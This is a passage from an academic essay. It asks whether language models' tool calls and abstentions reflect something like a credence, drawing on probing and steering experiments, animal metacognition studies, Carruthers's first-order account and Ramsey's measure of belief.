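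The same test suggests that the models' main difficulty was judging whether they needed a calculator, rather than acting on that judgement. Their judgements were usually poor, but once a model had stated one, its next step contradicted it on only 2% to 20% of the problems. Although a model may simply be staying consistent with what it has just written, the models do seem able to act on an explicit judgement about need.

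Cheng and colleagues causally tested only one of the two directions. When they pushed activations along the action direction, they reversed at least 94.5% of the mismatched choices on arithmetic and 66% to 99% on TruthfulQA. This shows that the direction controls whether the model calls a tool, but not what normally sets the activation along it. They did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what a model thinks it needs, and they acknowledge that this part of their evidence "remains correlational". But if a model calls tools because it registers a need, as premise 4 holds, strengthening that signal should make it call them more often, which they could have observed.

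### A probe that doesn't learn from outcomes

A probe trained without outcomes would avoid some of these problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, built one for a system called MeCo. They collected user requests together with replies saying whether each request called for a tool. A model processed these replies under two instructions, one to show strong metacognition and one to show weak. The researchers used the main direction in which its activations differed between the two as the probe.

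In use, MeCo has the model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool. The probe scores the activations at that word, and a program compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to call the tool. "Yes" and "No" have separate thresholds because correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones for "Yes" but lower for "No".

On a benchmark of 1,040 requests, Llama 3 8B's own answers to a short prompt were right 58.3% of the time, and MeCo raised this to 74.0%. A simpler method, which used no probe and only adjusted how probable "Yes" had to be for the system to call a tool, scored 62.7%, so the probe added about 11 points. It added only about one point on a test of whether to retrieve documents, where the model alone scored 63%, the simpler method 75% and MeCo 76%.

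The probe could also identify almost perfectly which of the two instructions a model had received, but that doesn't show that it measures how well a model knows its own limits. The tests don't show this either, because they use the same labels for every model. In the retrieval test, a question needs a search if it is about recent news and doesn't if it is about common knowledge, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun. MeCo could do well on this test by recognising questions about recent news. A more convincing study would build the probe without using outcomes, as Li and colleagues did, and then test it against each model's own failures, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues.

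### Confidence measured before the option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues went further by changing a model's internal state, though the choice they studied was whether to abstain. Their experiment had four phases. In the first, four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and could not abstain. The researchers took the models' confidence scores from this phase, so the option to abstain can't have influenced the scores. In the second phase, the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option.

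GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower. The confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain was about 0.38 for Gemma 3 27B and about 0.74 for DeepSeek 671B. An abstention by DeepSeek therefore indicates less doubt than one by Gemma.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions they declined. For DeepSeek, the two factors had almost equal weight: a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.05-point rise in the threshold. The figure was 1.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly responded to the thresholds at first, so the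 researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that worked best. How well a model applies its confidence to a rule can evidently depend on how the rule is phrased.

### What the steering changed

The third phase was the steering experiment on Gemma, which abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. To find a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations for the weak-preference questions from those for the strong-preference questions. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction can't simply represent the difference between right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this direction while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

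Between the most doubtful steering setting and the most confident one, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If Gemma gave the same answers at both settings to the questions it answered under the most doubtful one, about 51% of its additional answers were right. The additional questions were therefore only slightly harder for it.

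Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident or by lowering the level of confidence at which it answers. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these two effects. The method estimates how much steering changes each intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes the outcome, then multiplies the two. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in the rule linking confidence to abstention. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the first figure to 71.0%.

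This division is less informative than it looks, because the measured change in confidence is the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the best answer from 0.37 to 0.30 and raises that of abstaining from 0.25 to 0.35. The measured change in confidence is −0.07 − 0.10 = −0.17. But Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so it now abstains. The change in confidence, which is supposed to cause the abstention, therefore already contains most of that effect. It would be more convincing to steer the model on the original questions, with no option to abstain, and see whether its confidence in its answers changes there too.

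### Two readouts of confidence

Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, which is surprising because it was the worse guide to which answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues measured it by showing a model its own answer and having it choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained up to 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Most of the variation they explained in each score was independent of the other score, so the two scores seem to reflect different parts of a richer internal state.

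A probe trained on the same activations to detect correct answers had an AUROC of only 0.59, and token-based confidence did about as well, at 0.62. For these factual questions, at least, there was little sign that the model knew far more about its own accuracy than its confidence scores reflected. This makes it more plausible that the much better results for arithmetic came from the visible difficulty of the problems.

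Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no information about the next step. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant sending it to an imaginary user, or to say "I don't know". In nearly every test, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16, compared with close to zero for token-based confidence.

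This kind of difference can arise even if stated confidence is a perfectly calibrated credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in half its answers and 0.6 in the other half, and commits only to the first half. Its credence predicts its commitments with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers it is 90% sure of are wrong and many it is 60% sure of are right.

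To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). Stated confidence apparently includes something that affects commitment but has little to do with being right. This could be a systematic error in the model's credences, which can respond to misleading signs. It could also be a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from any belief about whether the answer is right. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer might help distinguish the two, because it should reduce the readiness to commit but leave a credence unchanged.

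Part of the study used Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. A probe on these activations predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probe directions were almost at right angles (cosine −0.01), much like the need and action directions in the tool experiments. Unlike in those experiments, Kumaran also intervened on the activations. He found the direction that separated high stated confidence from low, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token-based confidence. Steering Gemma 4 along the remaining direction towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it seldom abstained to begin with.

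This experiment answers one objection to the earlier steering experiment, which derived its steering direction partly from the probability of abstaining. This one used ratings the model gave before it could abstain. The result is good evidence that a state linked to stated confidence can cause a model to withhold its answer. But it comes from one model and 200 test questions, and the state may be a readiness to commit to an answer rather than a credence.

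### From abstaining to calling a tool

Some of this probably applies to information seeking. A model that can compare an internal state with a threshold when deciding whether to answer has at least one of the abilities it needs to search only when unsure. Researchers could also apply the same method to tool use by measuring a model's confidence without a tool, steering that confidence, and checking whether tool calls change. Existing interventions on information seeking have changed other things, such as the internal representation of an expert's price or the words of doubt in a model's reasoning.

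The confidence threshold for calling a tool differs from the threshold for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. A model should answer rather than abstain if its credence is above L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 when L = 1. If L = 1 and the model can instead give up 0.1 points to consult a source that is right 90% of the time, it should consult the source at any credence below 0.85. At a credence of 0.7, the model should answer if its only alternative is to abstain, but consult the source if it can. It also has to work out the second threshold from the source's accuracy and the points it gives up, which many of the models that You and colleagues tested failed to do. In the fourth phase of the abstention experiment, the prompt supplied the threshold, so the models didn't have to work it out.

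Abstaining and calling a tool also differ in form. In the first abstention experiment, models chose a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to abstain, so abstaining competed directly with the answers. A Qwen model starts a tool call with a special token, which developers may have trained it to produce for certain kinds of request. Even in the same network, confidence could control the choice of digit but have much less influence on the tool call.

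The timing of the decision may matter most. When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 at the end of the question, before it had seen the four options, they found almost no sign of either kind of confidence. In Gemma 4, the probe for correctness was close to chance at the end of the question, with an AUROC of 0.53, and improved only once the model had given an answer. But the models in the tool experiments decided whether to make a call as soon as they had read the question. They may not yet have had an answer to be confident about, only an impression of what kind of question it was. This would fit the finding that need was easy to detect in arithmetic, where the difficulty is clear from the kind of problem, and harder to detect in factual questions. If so, a call the model makes after drafting an answer could be better evidence of a credence than one it makes immediately.

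## Rival explanations of selective information seeking

Psychologists have argued for more than two decades about whether an animal that looks for information knows that it lacks that information. They can't ask an ape how sure it is, so they have had to use experiments to rule out other explanations. Most of those explanations have a counterpart for language models.

### Looking into tubes

Call and Carpenter introduced the best-known test, the tube task, in *Do apes and children know what they have seen?* (2001). An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes. On some trials the animal watches, and on others a barrier blocks its view. It can then bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas all look more often when they haven't seen where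 the food went.

An ape could seek information selectively by following a simple rule. It might have learned that looking helps it find food whenever there has been a barrier. It might look around by default until it sees food, and then reach for it. Or its urge to grab a particular tube might compete with its urge to look, so that it looks whenever no tube is especially attractive.

Experimenters have tested these rules by varying how hard it was to look and how good the food was. When looking took more effort, apes looked much less often when they already knew where the food was, but kept looking when they didn't. A learned response to the barrier wouldn't explain this difference. When the food was better, apes looked more often even if they had seen it being hidden, whereas a stronger urge to grab should have made them look less. Call compared them to a traveller who keeps checking for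 his passport. The comparison fits the theory of the value of information, because a small chance of error matters more when there is more to lose. But as Subias and colleagues point out, apes may just enjoy looking at good food.

The default rule does not easily explain two other findings. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* (Perdue, Evans and Beran, 2018), three chimpanzees sometimes saw where a less-preferred food was but not where the best food was, and they kept searching. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* found that apes also looked for hidden tools, which they can't eat, and did so more when the tools were completely hidden than when they were partly visible.

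The results for monkeys are less clear. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) tested ten wild monkeys with four tubes. On obvious trials, the experimenter put her finger into only the tube that held the food. On ambiguous trials, she put her fingers into all four. She made looking harder by lowering the apparatus. The table shows the share of trials on which the monkeys looked before choosing, when the reward was a food they liked less.

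| | Looking was easy | Looking was harder |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious trials | 56% | 29% |
| Ambiguous trials | 92% | 73% |

The monkeys responded to both ignorance and effort, as we would expect if a credence guided them. But they also looked on many trials where they had almost nothing to learn. On obvious trials they found the food 99% of the time without looking, and when they did look, they looked into the right tube first 95% of the time. Offering a peanut instead of the less-preferred food made no significant difference to the group. Five monkeys tended to cut back only on the unnecessary looks, though this was statistically significant in just three.

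Perdue and colleagues saw something similar when they gave three chimpanzees a piece of pipe for lifting the lids of five containers. The chimpanzees often lifted the lid of the container in which they had just seen the food. When the researchers made them reach for the pipe and give up the chance to choose immediately, all three began, with practice, to take the pipe mainly when they needed it. So an animal that searches indiscriminately when searching is easy may still be able to tell what it knows, and the same is true of a model whose training never penalised a search.

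### Confidence and seeking in people

People can rate their confidence, so experimenters can test whether it predicts information seeking after controlling for task difficulty. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, asked 15 people whether eight coloured shapes were on average more red or more blue. A right final answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5. On three-quarters of trials, people could give up 1 point after their first answer to see an easier version. Correcting a mistake gained 10 points, so the second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

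The researchers took confidence ratings from the other quarter of trials, when people couldn't look again. People looked again more often at the kinds of stimulus that left them less confident, even after the researchers controlled for the average colour, the spread of colours, accuracy and speed. This evidence is modest because the analysis compared each person's averages for eight kinds of stimulus, not individual trials. Confidence also can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had tried to match two kinds of stimulus for difficulty, and people looked again more often at one of them even though their confidence ratings for the two didn't differ.

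Desender and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. For each person, they trained a classifier to distinguish high from low confidence on trials without the option to look again, then used it to predict on which of the other trials that person would take the option. The classifier succeeded only with activity from about 350 milliseconds after the first answer, and they found no reliable signal before that answer. This resembles the Gemma results, where probes detected little sign of confidence until the model had candidate answers or had chosen one.

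In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) asked two samples of more than 360 American adults each to judge which of two boxes contained more flickering dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time. A right final answer earned 100 points, and looking again before giving it deducted 5 or 20. In both samples, people looked again less often when they were more confident and when the deduction was larger. The models in the study by You and colleagues showed only the response to confidence.

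Schulz and colleagues also found that people with more dogmatic views looked again slightly less often, although they were no more confident or accurate at first. Their decisions about whether to look again depended less on how confident they were. The relationship was weak, accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. Still, it illustrates how two equally unsure people can differ in how readily they act on their uncertainty.

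### Carruthers's first-order account

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that apes and monkeys make flexible decisions, but denies that they need to represent their own minds to do so. Part of his argument concerns experiments in which a macaque judges, for example, which of two lines is longer. A wrong choice brings a boring delay, and the macaque can skip the trial to avoid that risk. Macaques skip more often as the lines become harder to tell apart, and some researchers conclude that the animals are aware of being uncertain.

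In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) explain the macaque's skipping in terms of risk. The macaque imagines choosing a line, anticipates a likely delay, and dislikes the prospect, so skipping seems better. Its thoughts are about lines, delays and rewards. Philosophers call such thoughts first-order, and call thoughts about other thoughts second-order. Carruthers's earlier version of the account relied on strengths of belief and desire. In that version, if the macaque believes only weakly that the left line is longer, and wants to avoid the delay, it will skip the trial without considering how strong its belief is.

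A similar rule can explain choices about memory tests. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, suggests that an animal follows a rule to take the test only if a certain picture was on the screen, and its memory supplies the picture. If no picture comes to mind, it declines. The rule is about the screen, although the animal needs its memory to apply it.

The risk account has had some success in prediction. Capuchin monkeys rarely skipped hard trials when they had two options, and Carruthers and a co-author suggested that capuchins are less sensitive to risk. Later experimenters gave them six options, which lowered the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to under 20%. The capuchins then began to skip trials adaptively.

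Carruthers and Williams attribute searching to curiosity, which they describe as a motivating state whose content is a question. A monkey that didn't see where the food was hidden enters a state with the content "where is the food?", which drives it to search, much as fear drives it to run. The monkey wants to find the food but needn't want to gain knowledge. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* likewise argues that creatures with no conception of minds could be curious, though it allows that the metacognitive view is partly right.

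Curiosity can explain targeted searches as well as frequent ones, because a question can be specific. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, tested for targeted searches with cups that a monkey could inspect from above or below. Capuchins peeked more often when information was missing, but where they peeked didn't match which information was missing, and peeking in the right place didn't significantly improve their choices. Jordan and colleagues would have counted targeted searching as a sign that the monkeys knew what they didn't know. But a monkey that was curious whether there was food in the top of a cup would also look from above. Targeted searching would therefore be good evidence against a general habit of looking, but not against Carruthers's curiosity explanation.

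### Replies to Carruthers

Defenders of animal metacognition argue that Carruthers sets too strict a standard. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which requires concepts such as knowledge and belief, from a procedural kind that doesn't. In the procedural kind, a creature's brain registers features of its own processing, such as how quickly an answer arrives or how many alternatives compete with it. These signals produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, which guides what the creature does next.

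Studies of children give this distinction some support. Proust describes one in which children of about three and a half learned pairs of items and then took a memory test. Their explicit confidence ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces on the rating scale when they had answered correctly. Some process in them therefore tracked whether they remembered, even though they could not yet report it.

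Carruthers and Williams rely on a different separation between implicit and explicit tasks. With colleagues, they gave autistic and non-autistic adults a version of the skipping task and a task that required explicit confidence judgements. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping, but worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers had predicted this kind of result because he thinks we judge our own confidence using the abilities we use to read other people's minds. Proust could reply that the two tasks draw on her two kinds of metacognition, and Carruthers and Williams concede that the results don't rule out separate capacities. A near-zero correlation can also arise because a task measures individual differences poorly.

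The strongest evidence against a purely first-order account may come from brain damage. In their review of primate research, Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with impairments in part of the prefrontal cortex that could still remember or perceive something but behaved as if they couldn't. If a monkey's willingness to take a test depended only on whether a memory came to mind, the monkeys that remembered should have been willing to take it. There must be a further step between having the memory and acting on it. Carruthers could still say that this step assesses the risk of acting and isn't about the memory.

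Some of the dispute is about words. Proust, for example, suggests that the disagreement over Carruthers's description of two studies of young children is about how to define "metacognition". But the two views can also make different predictions. Suppose a language model is certain that Biden attended the University of Delaware but has several competing ways of saying so. The model will search more if its choice to search depends on how many phrases compete, but the number of phrases shouldn't matter if the choice depends on how likely the answer is to be true.

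### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

A model could have a credence of 0.7 that Sugeno won the award without believing that it is unsure who won, since that belief would be about the model itself rather than the award. Information seeking might therefore be evidence of the credence without being evidence that the model believes it is unsure.

An agent can follow the theory of the value of information without thinking about its own uncertainty. Whether it should consult a source depends on how the source's accuracy compares with the agent's credence, adjusted for the price and the stakes. The agent's credence has to influence the choice, but the agent needn't represent it as a credence. Similarly, a driver may slow down because the road is probably icy, without considering how sure she is about the ice.

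Carruthers's account is therefore a rival to the claim that an animal represents its own uncertainty, but not to the claim that it has something like a credence. The version based on strengths of belief assumes graded belief, though he has since abandoned that assumption. In *Belief and Knowledge*, he summarises an argument from his 2025 book that we should replace credences with ordinary beliefs whose content includes an approximate likelihood, such as "it is fairly likely that Sugeno won". An agent with that belief could accept and refuse the same prices as an agent with a credence of 0.7, so we can't tell them apart by experiments with prices, and the difference hardly matters if we define a credence by what it does.

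Showing that a model represents its own uncertainty is much harder. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the models complied to some extent. This goes further than the tube task because the instruction refers to confidence. But a model could follow it by abstaining whenever its answer is less than, say, 60% likely to be true, which is a judgement about the answer rather than about the model's own uncertainty.

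### The same rivals in language models

A cue in the question could play the same role as the barrier in the tube task. A model might search whenever it sees a recent date or an obscure name, regardless of what it knows. Statistical controls for wording and topic help. Kumaran and colleagues included them in a study of abstaining, and Ackerman did in a study of delegating to a teammate, but the study by You and colleagues did not. Keeping the question fixed and changing what the model knows would be more convincing. A researcher could train one of two copies of a model on documents that state the answer, then ask both the same question. If only the other copy searched, the wording couldn't explain the difference. Comparing two existing models would be easier. If searching depends on what a model knows, each model's searches should follow its own confidence more closely than the other's. Published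 work on tool calls seems to include neither test.

A model may search out of trained habit, just as an ape may look by default. To test for this, a researcher can put the answer in the prompt, as an experimenter lets an ape watch the food go into the tube, and see whether the model still searches. Tang and colleagues did something close to this when they counted the searches an agent made after it had found enough evidence. The agent made so many that habit is a good explanation of its behavior.

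Experiments with pigeons, rats and dogs suggest how such a habit might form. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues (2012) found that these animals don't readily look for information as primates do, but will choose an option that provides it when forced to pick. The researchers suggest that this preference may be a form of sign-tracking, in which an animal is drawn to a signal that has accompanied food. If training rewards a model for right answers and most of them follow a search, the model could become drawn to searching in a similar way.

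A habit that applied equally to every question could explain why the models in You and colleagues' study asked so often overall, but not why they asked more often when they were less confident. Researchers can also check what a model searches for. If it has to work out a company's revenue per employee and knows only the revenue, it should search for the number of employees. Jordan and colleagues looked for this kind of match between search and missing information in capuchins, but studies of over-searching in language models mostly count searches without checking whether each one is for information the model lacks.

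When every question comes with the same prompt, the prompt's wording can't by itself explain why a model asks for help with some questions and not others. But it can change how often the model asks, as You and colleagues found when they added a sentence that left the offer of free help unchanged. That would make any number inferred from the model's choices unreliable. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with many equivalent prompts and check that the price at which the model stops asking stays the same. You and colleagues did part of this by rotating the answer labels. Kumaran and colleagues tried different wordings, but only to find the one that worked best, not to test robustness.

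A model might decide when to seek help from signs that a question is hard for anyone, rather than from its own confidence. A teacher can often use such signs to predict which sums a pupil will get wrong without knowing what the pupil thinks. In the human experiments, Schulz and colleagues controlled for this by giving each person equally difficult judgements. For language models, Ackerman has the most direct controls, because he allowed for how hard people would find the questions. Confidence still predicted most models' choices to delegate. Kumaran and colleagues also controlled for difficulty. Cheng and colleagues, who trained probes to detect when a model needed a calculator, reported no comparable control, although the length of a sum is an obvious sign of its difficulty. The most informative questions are those that look harder or easier than they are for a particular model, such as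 a question about an obscure fact that it happens to know. A model that relies on its own knowledge should answer that question without help.

The most serious rival explanation of You and colleagues' main experiment, in which a model chose a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to consult an expert, may be that the responses compete for probability. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.3 on every question, whatever the terms, and divides the other 0.7 among the answers in proportion to its credences. If its credence in the best answer is 0.8, that answer gets 0.56, which is more than 0.3, so the model answers. If its credence is 0.4, the answer gets 0.28, so the model consults. Such a model would consult more often when less confident, regardless of the expert's accuracy or the points charged, and even when consulting was certain to lose points. You and colleagues found roughly this pattern.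 If 5 had a probability of 0.45 instead, the model would consult whenever its credence in the best answer was below about 0.82.

To exclude competition, an experimenter has to separate the choice to seek help from the choice of an answer, as psychologists do when they let a monkey decline a test before it sees the options. The relationship with confidence was weaker but generally still present when Ackerman had models decide whether to delegate before answering, and when You and colleagues had models consult the expert through a tool call. Competition probably exaggerates the effect of confidence in the digit format without accounting for all of it. If competition did account for all of it, the model's credences among the answers would still be affecting its choice, but the model would not have weighed them against the price.

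### Three readings of a weak response to price

The idea of measuring belief by what someone would give up to ask is a century old. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey imagines standing at a crossroads and thinking that one road is probably right. He sees someone far off across the fields who could tell him the way. The more confident he is, the less far he will walk to ask, so the distance he would walk measures his confidence. If the right destination is worth r, the wrong one is worth w, and the greatest inconvenience he would accept is k, his degree of belief is

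1 − k/(r − w)

With r = 1 and w = −L, this is the limit for perfect information, 1 − k/(1 + L). Ramsey needed the formula because he thought a degree of belief was, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because we feel very little about the things we take most for granted.

The models that You and colleagues studied would give up almost any amount for information, so Ramsey's formula gives impossible answers for some of their choices. One explanation is that these models have credences but weigh them badly against what they must give up. This is reasonable given how we treat humans and other animals. Dogmatic people act on their doubts less than others do, and the macaques ignored the difference between a peanut and a piece of carrot, yet nobody concludes that they have no idea how likely they are to be right.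 Several of the models' failures also suggest that the weighing is the problem, and the models chose much better when they saw both expected scores written out. Smolin and Wilder, who studied other models, found that a single hidden number could predict a capable model's statements, decisions and bets fairly well. This makes bad weighing look like a narrow fault rather than a sign that the models lack credences.

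This explanation could be made to fit any result. A defender could attribute a credence of 0.9 or 0.2 to the same model and blame faulty weighing for any mismatch with its behavior. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence of the credence, and that evidence sometimes conflicts.

Another possibility is that a model has several states that each play part of the role of a credence, with none playing all of it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Different states might meet different conditions. Token probabilities are somewhat better than stated confidence at identifying right answers, while stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments,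 token probabilities and stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4.

A low correlation alone doesn't show that there are two states. If each score correlated at 0.6 with one underlying credence and their errors were independent, the two scores would correlate at only 0.36. But random errors shouldn't be predictable from the model's activations, and Kumaran and colleagues' probes could predict parts of each score that were independent of the other. This favours separate states, although one might be a credence and the other a tendency to commit to answers. Smolin and Wilder's results count against this reading for the more capable models they tested.

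On the most sceptical reading, the confidence signal in You and colleagues' models isn't a credence. On Ramsey's view, and on Keeling and Street's definition, a credence produces a choice by combining with what an agent wants. A signal that makes asking more likely by the same amount, whether help is free or certain to lose points, doesn't combine with wants in this way. It may still be useful, as a smoke alarm is useful although it sounds just as loudly for burnt toast as for a house fire. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use is easier to satisfy, since the signal might well affect the output. Competition between the digits would explain how the signal could affect a choice without guiding it as a belief would.

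This reading fits the small models in the main experiment better than language models in general. All seven small models ran without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol handled stated prices and probabilities almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, though the uncertainty there was about its partners. Someone who thinks the small models have credences could also object that the signal in them might function fully as a credence in other choices, or after some instruction in using prices.

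Training can test that objection. Suppose a researcher teaches a model to weigh prices using prompts that state its accuracy, then removes the statement. If the model already had a credence and lacked only the skill of weighing it, it should now apply that skill to its own confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran almost exactly this test on Qwen3.5-9B. When the prompt didn't state an accuracy, the model made one up and chose poorly. So for this model, on predictions about human decisions, faulty weighing wasn't the only problem. It may have had no usable credence about its own predictions, or it may have had one but not used it in the new calculation. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the model's confidence in each prediction beforehand, then training it to put that number into the calculation. If its choices improved on new subjects as well, this would show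 that the measured confidence could serve as a credence once training connected it to the choice.
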